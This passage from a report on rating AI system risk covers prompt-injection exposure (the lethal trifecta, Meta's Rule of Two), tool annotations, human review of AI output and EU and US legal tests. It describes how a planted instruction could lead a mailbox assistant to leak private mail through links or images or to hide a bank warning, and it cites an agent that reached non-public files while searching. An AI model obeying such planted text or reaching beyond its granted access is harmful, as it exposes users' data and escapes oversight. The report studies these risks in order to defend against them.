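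Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changing data, which an attacker may want to do without stealing any. A spam sorter that used a language model would have all three of Meta's properties, since it reads strangers' mail, has access to a private mailbox and moves messages. It lacks Willison's trifecta because it can't send anything out, but a planted instruction could still make it hide a warning from the owner's bank. Prompt injection wouldn't affect a spam sorter that only counted suspicious words, because it doesn't follow instructions in the mail. The assessor therefore has to know what kind of software is using the rights.

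Meta gives the example of a hypothetical "Email-Bot" that reads its owner's mail and sends replies. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or restrict sending by limiting it to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. If the bot read mail only from trusted senders, it would miss much of what its owner wants help with, and without private mail it would have nothing to do, so the practical choice is to restrict sending.

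For a travel assistant, another hypothetical agent, Meta suggests opening only web addresses from trusted sources, and none that the agent has put together itself. The mailbox assistant's administrator could similarly approve a list of sites, but the assistant would then have to refuse most links in strangers' emails, which may be the ones its owner wants it to open.

Another option is to split the work between two sessions. The first opens the web page without access to the mailbox and passes the text to the second, which can read the mailbox but cannot communicate externally. Meta accepts this kind of one-way switch within a single session. An instruction hidden in the page could still distort the answer, but it couldn't cause the owner's mail to be sent to anyone. This protection holds only if the program that displays the answer doesn't load outside images or show live links.

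The assistant could instead ask its owner to approve each link. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and a web address that contains stolen text could look much like any other long address. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a familiar service's name isn't enough information. Most owners could answer the question "Send part of this email to an unknown site?", but it is hard to build software that can detect when to ask it.

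An agent can follow the Rule of Two and still do harm. Meta accepts, for example, a research assistant that fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary web addresses, as long as it runs in a sandbox with little private data. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare incident had a similar job and reached non-public files while looking for an answer. The published accounts mention no planted instruction. Meta designed the rule against prompt injection and cautions that it doesn't sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes. Following the rule is therefore not enough to put a system in a low tier.

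### Proposed annotations and their status

Client software could do the pooling automatically if tools came with the right labels. The Model Context Protocol's existing annotations aren't detailed enough for that, but Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, describes three additions from a public discussion in March 2026:

- sensitiveHint would mark a tool that accesses or returns sensitive data, such as passwords or financial records.
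- egressHint would mark a tool that can transmit data outside the system, for example by sending email or uploading files.
- reversibleHint would separate effects that someone can undo, such as moving a file to the trash, from permanent ones.

With the first two, a client could notice that a session had read private data and then block outbound tools or ask the user first. A more detailed proposal by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI would also label what a tool returns. Under it, a session's sensitivity level could rise but never fall, so a client couldn't treat the session as safe again just because the latest tool call was harmless.

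The new labels would fill a gap. Dumbris reports that VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, runs tools marked read-only without asking the user. If a client like that ran the mailbox assistant, and both of its tools were accurately labeled read-only, an attacker's instruction could trigger the mail search and then the link opener without any prompt to the user. But egressHint would help only if developers set it correctly. A developer who thinks of a link opener as a way to bring information in might mark it as unable to send anything out.

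None of these additions had become part of the protocol by late November 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists the GitHub and OpenAI proposal and three related ones as drafts. The project's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* defines a draft as a proposal that has a sponsor but is still under informal review. The group studying the proposals can recommend changes but can't make them. The project's *MCP Extensions* lists its official optional add-ons, and none of them is for annotations.

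The next version of the Model Context Protocol is due on 30 March 2027. On the project's usual schedule, a proposal must be final two and a half months before a release, which would be mid-January. The maintainers plan to move late proposals to a later version rather than delay the release. Dumbris, whose own product relies on annotations, expected the sensitivity and outbound hints to arrive in a future version, and that may still happen. Until then, assessors have to record this information themselves.

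### A corrected inventory for the mailbox assistant

The mailbox assistant's original inventory listed only "read". The corrected version below covers each route by which data enters or leaves, including the display program, and then the session as a whole.

| Route | Listed right | Actual rights | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound transfer | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
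| Search and read mail | Read | Read | Yes, including password resets | Yes, anyone can write in | No | No change to undo |
| Open a web link | Read | Read, send | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, to whoever runs the site | No, once data has left |
| Display the reply | None | Send, if it loads outside images or shows live links | Yes, the reply may quote mail | Yes, the reply may repeat it | Yes, under the same condition | No, once data has left |
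| Whole session | Read | Read, send | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, once data has left |

The last row should determine the tier. Because the assistant has all three abilities and nothing checks its outbound requests, it doesn't belong in the lowest tier with the policy search tool. If the administrator removes the link opener and makes the display program show only plain text, the outbound column changes to "no" in every row. The assistant is then really read-only, and a lower tier is easier to defend.

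The first row is right only if the assistant's login to the mail server can't also send or delete mail. Even a correct inventory can go out of date. OpenAI points out that a read-only connector may later gain a write action or a new destination, and recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. Each entry therefore needs a date and a named owner.

No inventory of this kind records what people do with the output. Suppose the assistant summarises a letter from a landlord and gives the reply deadline as the 30th instead of the 13th. The assistant has the same rights whether the owner opens the letter and catches the mistake or relies on the summary and misses the deadline. Meta's Rule of Two does not cover misinformation in an agent's response.

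The benefits scorer would do well on the corrected inventory. It reads private data, and some of its input is untrusted because claimants fill in their own forms, but it can't make changes or send anything outside the agency. It therefore has two of Meta's three properties, which the Rule of Two allows. The inventory would stay the same if the agency stopped using the scores or started suspending payments to everyone in the top 2%.

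## Rating autonomy by how far people check the output

The benefits scorer's autonomy, unlike its rights, depends on how the agency uses the scores. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation for remotely steered undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces later autonomy scales for self-driving cars and AI agents to that scale.

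These scales describe the part a person should play. An assessor also needs evidence that the person really plays it.

### Ten levels, four functions and five roles

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described the ten levels in general terms in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1, the person does everything without help. At level 2 the computer offers every option, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. At level 7 it always tells the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, at level 9 it determines whether to tell the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person entirely.

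For someone assigning a tier, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the approver is on holiday, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead. The assessor can tell the levels apart by asking what happens when nobody responds. With the benefits scorer, the investigations open anyway because the standing rule requires them.

Parasuraman and colleagues split automation into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. They do this because a single number doesn't suit a system that automates only part of a job.

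| System | Acquire information | Analyse it | Select a decision | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits scorer | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic for whom to investigate, officer for the finding | Officer |
| Policy search tool | Automatic, once asked | Automatic | Member of staff | Member of staff |
| Mailbox assistant | Automatic, once asked | Automatic | Owner | Owner |
| Spam sorter | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
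| Refund agent | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

The benefits scorer has no power to act, but its analysis and part of the decision are fully automatic. Action rights cover only the first function (read rights) and the last (write and send rights), so a permissions list leaves out most of what the scorer does.

The policy search tool's analysis is also fully automatic, but it is much less worrying because a member of staff still makes the decision. For a read-only tool, the assessor should look most closely at the third function, decision selection.

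*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, rates autonomy by the user's role instead. ARC has adopted the paper's five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
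| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

The level name "consultant" can cause confusion. In Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent runs the project. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the consultant and helps only when a person calls on it. An assessor who writes "consultant level" in a file should also state whether the consultant is the user or the AI.

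The five roles fit a person who has asked an agent to do something, but nobody asks the benefits scorer to score a particular claim. If the officers count as its users, they are closest to observers, though an individual officer probably can't even switch it off. The essay also allows a user to be another AI agent, so an "approver" may be software, but only a person's check counts as effective review.

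The essay proposes measuring an agent's level by running it on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement in stages until it succeeds. The least involvement that works sets the level. This measures how much help an agent needs to finish a task, but not whether anyone would notice if it finished with a wrong answer.

Approval can also be too cursory to reduce risk much. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of a level 4 agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval, and describes it as about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval. The paper lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for level 4.

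### Doctors with wrong advice

Much of the evidence on rubber-stamping comes from medicine, where researchers can use cases with known answers and put errors into the advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

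| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers could see the image the whole time, and even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The figures probably overstate the effect of bad advice, since the middle column reflects help from correct suggestions as well as the readers' own skill. The researchers also simulated the product and made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, so the results don't predict error rates in a clinic.

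Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The group given suggestions with serious errors inserted had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than the group given error-free suggestions. As with the mammograms, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone.

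Explanations may not help much either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Warnings about specific cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small.

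Not every study finds heavy deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and lost accuracy as a result. The paper reports this as 0.2% of all observations, but an assessor should use the rate among the 120 wrong predictions, which is 10%. That is far lower than the mammogram results suggest. Both groups could see the images, so access to evidence doesn't explain the difference, but the difficulty of checking might. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently.

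### Doctors who ignore good advice

People also reject advice they should take. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Access to the model made no significant difference to their scores. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so those who had access to it missed much of the available benefit. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved with AI help, but the two together didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

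*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes in the same people. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

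Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64.3%). In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17. Based on the published counts, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so physicians would have scored higher on average by copying every answer. A hospital might still prefer to have the physician decide, because copying would have turned all 48 of those correct answers into errors.

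When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no cited source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the gap. Still, evidence can mislead a reviewer, especially if the system under review chose it.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice, from omission errors, where someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. The medical trials mostly measured commission errors. The benefits scorer can cause both, because officers act on high scores but not on low ones.

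### Persuasion by conversation alone

A chatbot that can only talk has no write or send right, but it can still change what people do with their money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the last experiment, people chatted by text with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A control group chatted about something non-political. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

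Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The sums were small, the participants had chosen to take part in paid research, and text chat may not suit canvassers who usually work face to face. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. But the original donations were real, and donors who later change their minds don't get their money back.

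On the ten-level scale, this chatbot is no higher than level 4, because it only makes suggestions and the donor decides. That rating assumes the donor can judge what the chatbot tells them. Across the experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that their conversation partner had lied was barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

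The AI's advantage seems to come partly from the volume of text it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When it was limited to human-length messages at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. This gives assessors another reason to ask how much time people have to check what they read, including when they are the ones affected.

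### Approval rates for AI agents

AI coding agents provide data from real work because they can log each request for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% and argues that many approvals are not meaningful reviews.

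Users may be approving requests without reading them, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose 3% of an agent's commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would stop all of them and approve the other 97% of requests. Someone who rejected 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only 3% of the dangerous commands on average. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of them may want a different plan, but few people would reject so many without reading them.

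Distinguishing careful approval from habit requires planting requests that a reviewer should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, didn't tell them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

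The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Anthropic was also making the case for "auto mode", which replaces most requests with an automatic check and blocked 89% of the same commands. Users might do better on their own code, but even if they caught three times as many commands, they would miss more than half.

Auto mode makes a dangerous command less likely to run, but it also increases the agent's autonomy because no person decides on most commands. An assessor should record the automatic check as a safeguard and keep the autonomy rating high.

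Approval rates also leave out requests that users never see. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarises a separate Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed.

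Fewer interventions can also mean that the software has improved. Between August and December 2025, interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Records of finished work have similar limits. Amplifying (2026) sampled 268 accepted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that AI agents had written in significant code repositories, and found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. A developer may have read the code before proposing it, which a count of formal reviewers would miss. The share with a human reviewer was 79.5% for GitHub Copilot and 44.4% for Claude Code. Both tools write code, so an assessor can't infer the amount of review from the kind of tool.

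### A test for effective review

Effective review requires time, information and authority, and the reviewer must sometimes reject the output. An assessor can check all four using records most organisations already have and a small experiment. The law has its own standards for human involvement, and a review may meet those without being effective, or the reverse.

An assessor can judge whether reviewers have enough time by dividing their hours by the number of cases and comparing the result with how long an experienced colleague takes to check a case properly. To judge whether they have enough information, the assessor can find out if they see the underlying evidence, including some that the system didn't select. To judge their authority, the assessor can compare the work of disagreeing with the work of agreeing. Reviewers have a reason to agree if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing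 takes a form and a manager's signature.

The last step compares the overturn rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, with the known error rate. An overturn rate of 1% may be acceptable for a system that is wrong 1% of the time, but if the system is wrong 30% of the time, reviewers are missing nearly all of its errors. The assessor should count only errors a reviewer could have caught with the evidence available at the time.

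The benefits scorer currently fails because nobody reviews its list before the investigations begin. Suppose the agency has an officer look at each of the 2,000 flagged claims, with the option to drop a claim before the claimant hears anything. The officer spends two hours a week on this for 50 weeks, or three minutes per claim. The officer sees the score and the claim form, needs a supervisor's signature to drop a claim, and drops 40 over the year.

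To find the error rate, the agency takes 100 flagged claims from the previous year whose investigations have finished. It hides the scores and results, and asks experienced officers to judge each claim from the records available when it was flagged. They need about 20 minutes per claim. In 30 cases they clear the claimant, and the investigation also found nothing. At that rate, 600 of the 2,000 claims would be errors. With a sample of 100, the true number could be from about 420 to 780, but even if it is 420, dropping 40 claims catches fewer than one in ten of the errors.

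The agency then tries a fuller check and compares the two.

| | Three-minute check | Fuller check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Evidence | Score and claim form | Claim form, payroll and address records, score shown last |
| Authority to drop a claim | Needs a supervisor's signature | Officer's own, with a one-line reason |
| Claims dropped | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) |
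| Clearable claims dropped | At most 40 of 600 (7%) | About 450 of 600 (75%) |
| Honest claimants still investigated | At least 960 | About 550 |
| Effective review? | No | Yes |

The fuller check takes about 670 hours a year instead of 100. If each investigation takes six hours, dropping 500 of them saves the agency 3,000 hours, which is more than the roughly 570 extra hours spent checking.

A high overturn rate can mislead too, because an officer who dropped a quarter of the claims at random would also have an overturn rate of 25%. The agency therefore investigates a random 50 of the 500 dropped claims and finds fraud in five. That suggests the officers dropped about 50 fraudulent claims along with the 450 honest ones. Chanda and colleagues use two measures for the same reason, since a reviewer can fail by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting right ones.

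The agency can also repeat Anthropic's experiment. It takes some of the 30 claims that the experienced officers cleared, changes the names, and slips them into the weekly lists, some near the top and some near the end. No claimant is at risk, because the cases have already closed. If officers drop most of the claims near the top and few of those near the end, the lists are probably too long.

Even the fuller check leaves out the other 98,000 claims. If the agency investigated a random 500 of them each year and 1% were fraudulent, it would find about five. That would give a rough estimate of how much fraud the scorer misses, but five cases are too few to show a small change from one year to the next.

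A three-point scale is enough to record the result. Autonomy is low if a person effectively reviews every output before it takes effect, medium if effective review covers only some outputs, and high if it covers few or none. The benefits scorer's autonomy is high now, and would stay high with the three-minute check but fall to medium with the fuller one. The refund agent and the spam sorter also have high autonomy. The owner's 30 days to restore a message already count towards the spam sorter's consequence rating, so counting them here too would credit the same safeguard twice.

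The policy search tool has low autonomy if staff open the rule it cites before they rely on an answer, and medium autonomy if they open it only when an answer looks odd. The mailbox assistant probably has medium autonomy, because its owner will open some of the original messages and trust the summary for the rest.

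## Legal tests for when advice counts as a decision

With the fuller check, officers drop a quarter of the claims that the benefits scorer flags, and the scorer's autonomy rating falls from high to medium. Its legal status may change too, depending on the law. Some laws cover only software that decides without a person, while others apply whenever an output could change a person's decision. The EU's AI Act starts with the software's purpose.

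### Intended purpose and Annex III

Article 6 of the AI Act creates two groups of high-risk systems. The first consists of products and safety components that need an outside assessment under existing EU law, which covers goods such as lifts and medical devices. The second consists of systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count. A read-only tool that advises officials or managers will normally be high-risk only if its purpose is on this list.

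A system's purpose is whatever its provider intends. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, so an agency that builds a scorer for its own use is also a provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the purpose on the instructions, sales material and technical documents taken together. If a company sells an assistant for every kind of office work, its purpose includes any high-risk use that is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, unless the company consistently rules that use out. Terms of service that forbid ranking job applicants won't keep the assistant off the high-risk list if the sales demonstration shows it ranking them.

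Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't remove high-risk status either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect whether the system falls under Annex III. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. The benefits scorer therefore has the same status whether its scores get no check, the three-minute check or the fuller one.

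The first test is a system's purpose, so a tool for ranking job applicants is on the list even if every recruiter ignores the ranking. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes the key consideration in the draft as a system's actual influence on employment decisions, which is a fair account of how a system can lose an exemption.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions.

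| Exemption | Example that qualifies | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding anomalies in a teacher's past marks | Changing a mark without proper human review |
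| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefit | Recommending how to decide a claim |

All four conditions depend on whether an output materially influences a decision, meaning that it affects the decision's substance and so its outcome. The European Commission doesn't ask a provider whose system meets a condition to assess the remaining risk separately. But it wants providers to interpret each condition narrowly and apply it only to systems that don't materially influence decisions.

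A read-only tool can easily lose the procedural exemption. Under the draft, a visa tool keeps the exemption if it only scans documents, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, but loses it if it labels material "useful" or "less useful" for the official's assessment. The label doesn't change the documents, but an official with forty files to review will probably read the "useful" ones first and may never open the rest.

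The draft treats a tool that flags incomplete visa forms for return to the applicant more leniently, since it could count as procedural. If a benefits agency used a similar tool, wrongly flagging a complete form would delay the claimant's money.

The exemption for past decisions allows the widest use of software to challenge a person's judgment, but only after that person has made the decision. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in completed eligibility checks. The tool has to supply information about each discrepancy, and a reviewer has to weigh that information alongside what the original official considered. The tool can't propose outcomes on live cases. A benefits agency could use such a tool to find out whether some officers close investigations on much weaker evidence than others.

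The preparatory exemption depends on whether the output gives general background or evaluates the case. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about whether that applicant qualifies for care benefits is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision.

Summaries are harder to classify. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a handler who decides on healthcare benefits, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption depends on handlers doing this. If a summary leaves out the one test result that supports a claim, a handler who relies on the summary may refuse the claim. Doctors in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong advice even with the image in front of them, so an instruction to read the reports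 seems a weak basis for an exemption.

Providers initially decide whether their own systems are exempt, and they save money if a system is classified as lower risk. A provider must write down the system's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database, where customers can look it up. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

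### Profiling and linked systems

None of the exemptions apply to an Annex III system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Merely grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. Customs software that assesses a shipping container's risk from its route and contents doesn't profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

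A tool can lose an exemption by profiling people other than those the decision is about. The European Commission describes a recruitment tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise qualify for the exemption for past decisions, but profiling the recruiters disqualifies it.

Profiling doesn't make a system high-risk if the system's purpose isn't listed in Annex III. A shop that ranks newsletter subscribers by how likely they are to buy, in order to choose who gets a discount code, is profiling them, but Annex III doesn't list that use.

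The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so splitting a system up does not necessarily qualify its parts for an exemption. Suppose the benefits agency replaced its scorer with three separate programs to copy data from claim forms into a table, calculate a number for each claim, and sort the numbers. The first program's task is close to one of the Act's own examples of a narrow procedural task, but the three programs would count as a single high-risk system, and none of them could claim an exemption. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

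The Commission's rule resembles checking an assistant's tools together for the lethal trifecta, but it covers combinations that serve an intended purpose, while an attacker can combine tools in ways nobody planned. A component stays outside the high-risk system if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed the outputs that influence decisions. For instance, a scanner that only archives closed files wouldn't become high-risk just because the agency also runs a scorer.

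### The scorer and the search tool under the draft

One of the draft's examples is almost identical to the benefits scorer. A system flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud, and a human case handler then assesses whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The European Commission classifies the system as high-risk because the flag determines whether an application faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

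The benefits scorer also evaluates how likely each claimant is to have committed fraud, which is profiling, so no exemption is available. Its influence is easy to demonstrate. Officers investigate the claim ranked 2,000th but not the one ranked 2,001st, although the two may be almost identical and a small change in one score is enough to swap them.

The policy search tool resembles an example of a preparatory task, in which a system points officials to legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case. If staff use the tool to help decide benefit claims, its provider can probably exempt it. If they use it only to look up rules on office expenses, it isn't on the list, so it needs no exemption.

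That could change even if the tool's rights stay the same. Suppose a member of staff types in a claimant's income and household details and asks whether she qualifies. An answer about her case is no longer general background, and the tool now does the same job as the high-risk legal chatbot. The agency could design the tool to return only the text of the relevant rules, and describe it that way in the instructions and training material. But if the training material includes sample questions about individual claimants, the exemption will be hard to defend.

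### The draft's status and the new dates

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so the examples may still change.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. For Annex III systems, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The new date doesn't depend on when the standards are ready.

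Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in use before the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agency that already runs a benefits scorer could therefore have until then to comply, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. In the meantime, claimants have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

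### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

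The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a clerk approve everything the software recommends. European data protection authorities partly closed that gap with guidance that requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But often one company calculates a score and another decides what to do with it, so the first can argue that it only gives advice.

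A woman failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a lender a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

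In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

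The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, and half probably isn't, but much of the range between them is unsettled. An assessor should count how often lenders refuse applicants with bad scores, because a bad score can still decide the outcome even if lenders also refuse some applicants with good scores for other reasons.

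The benefits agency calculates its own scores, so it can't blame another company for them. No person chooses which claims to investigate, so that decision is solely automated. The remaining question is whether an investigation affects claimants significantly enough to meet the legal test. It almost certainly does if the agency withholds payment while it investigates, but the agency has a better argument that it doesn't if it only asks for one more payslip.

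With the three-minute check, officers follow the score for 98% of flagged claims, which looks like drawing strongly on it. With the fuller check, they weigh other evidence before they see the score, so the agency could reasonably say that its officers make the decision. The protection of Article 22 can therefore depend on how well people review the output, unlike high-risk status under the AI Act.

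Article 22 may change because the EU is revising the GDPR. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has agreed its negotiating position.

### "Principal basis" and other American wordings

White House memo M-25-21 sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees it.

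The result depends heavily on which decision an agency considers. Suppose a federal agency ran the benefits scorer. The score is the only basis for choosing whom to investigate, but a finding of fraud rests mostly on what the officer discovers. An agency that named only the final finding in its paperwork could therefore conclude that the scorer isn't high-impact. To avoid this, an assessor should list every decision along the trace, including decisions to investigate, delay or ask for more documents, and test each one.

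"Principal" also leaves out software that contributes one factor among several. If a loan officer gives equal weight to four scores, it is hard to call any of them a principal basis for the decision, although each could change the outcome.

California's privacy regulator chose a narrower test in its rules on automated decisions, completed in 2025. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that was a key factor in a human decision, but the regulator dropped this after businesses objected. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January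 2027 to comply.

California's conditions for human involvement are close to this report's definition of effective review. They require the reviewer to have information and authority, but they don't require a minimum review time or evidence that the reviewer ever rejects an output. So a business could formally meet them with a trained reviewer who approves every output.

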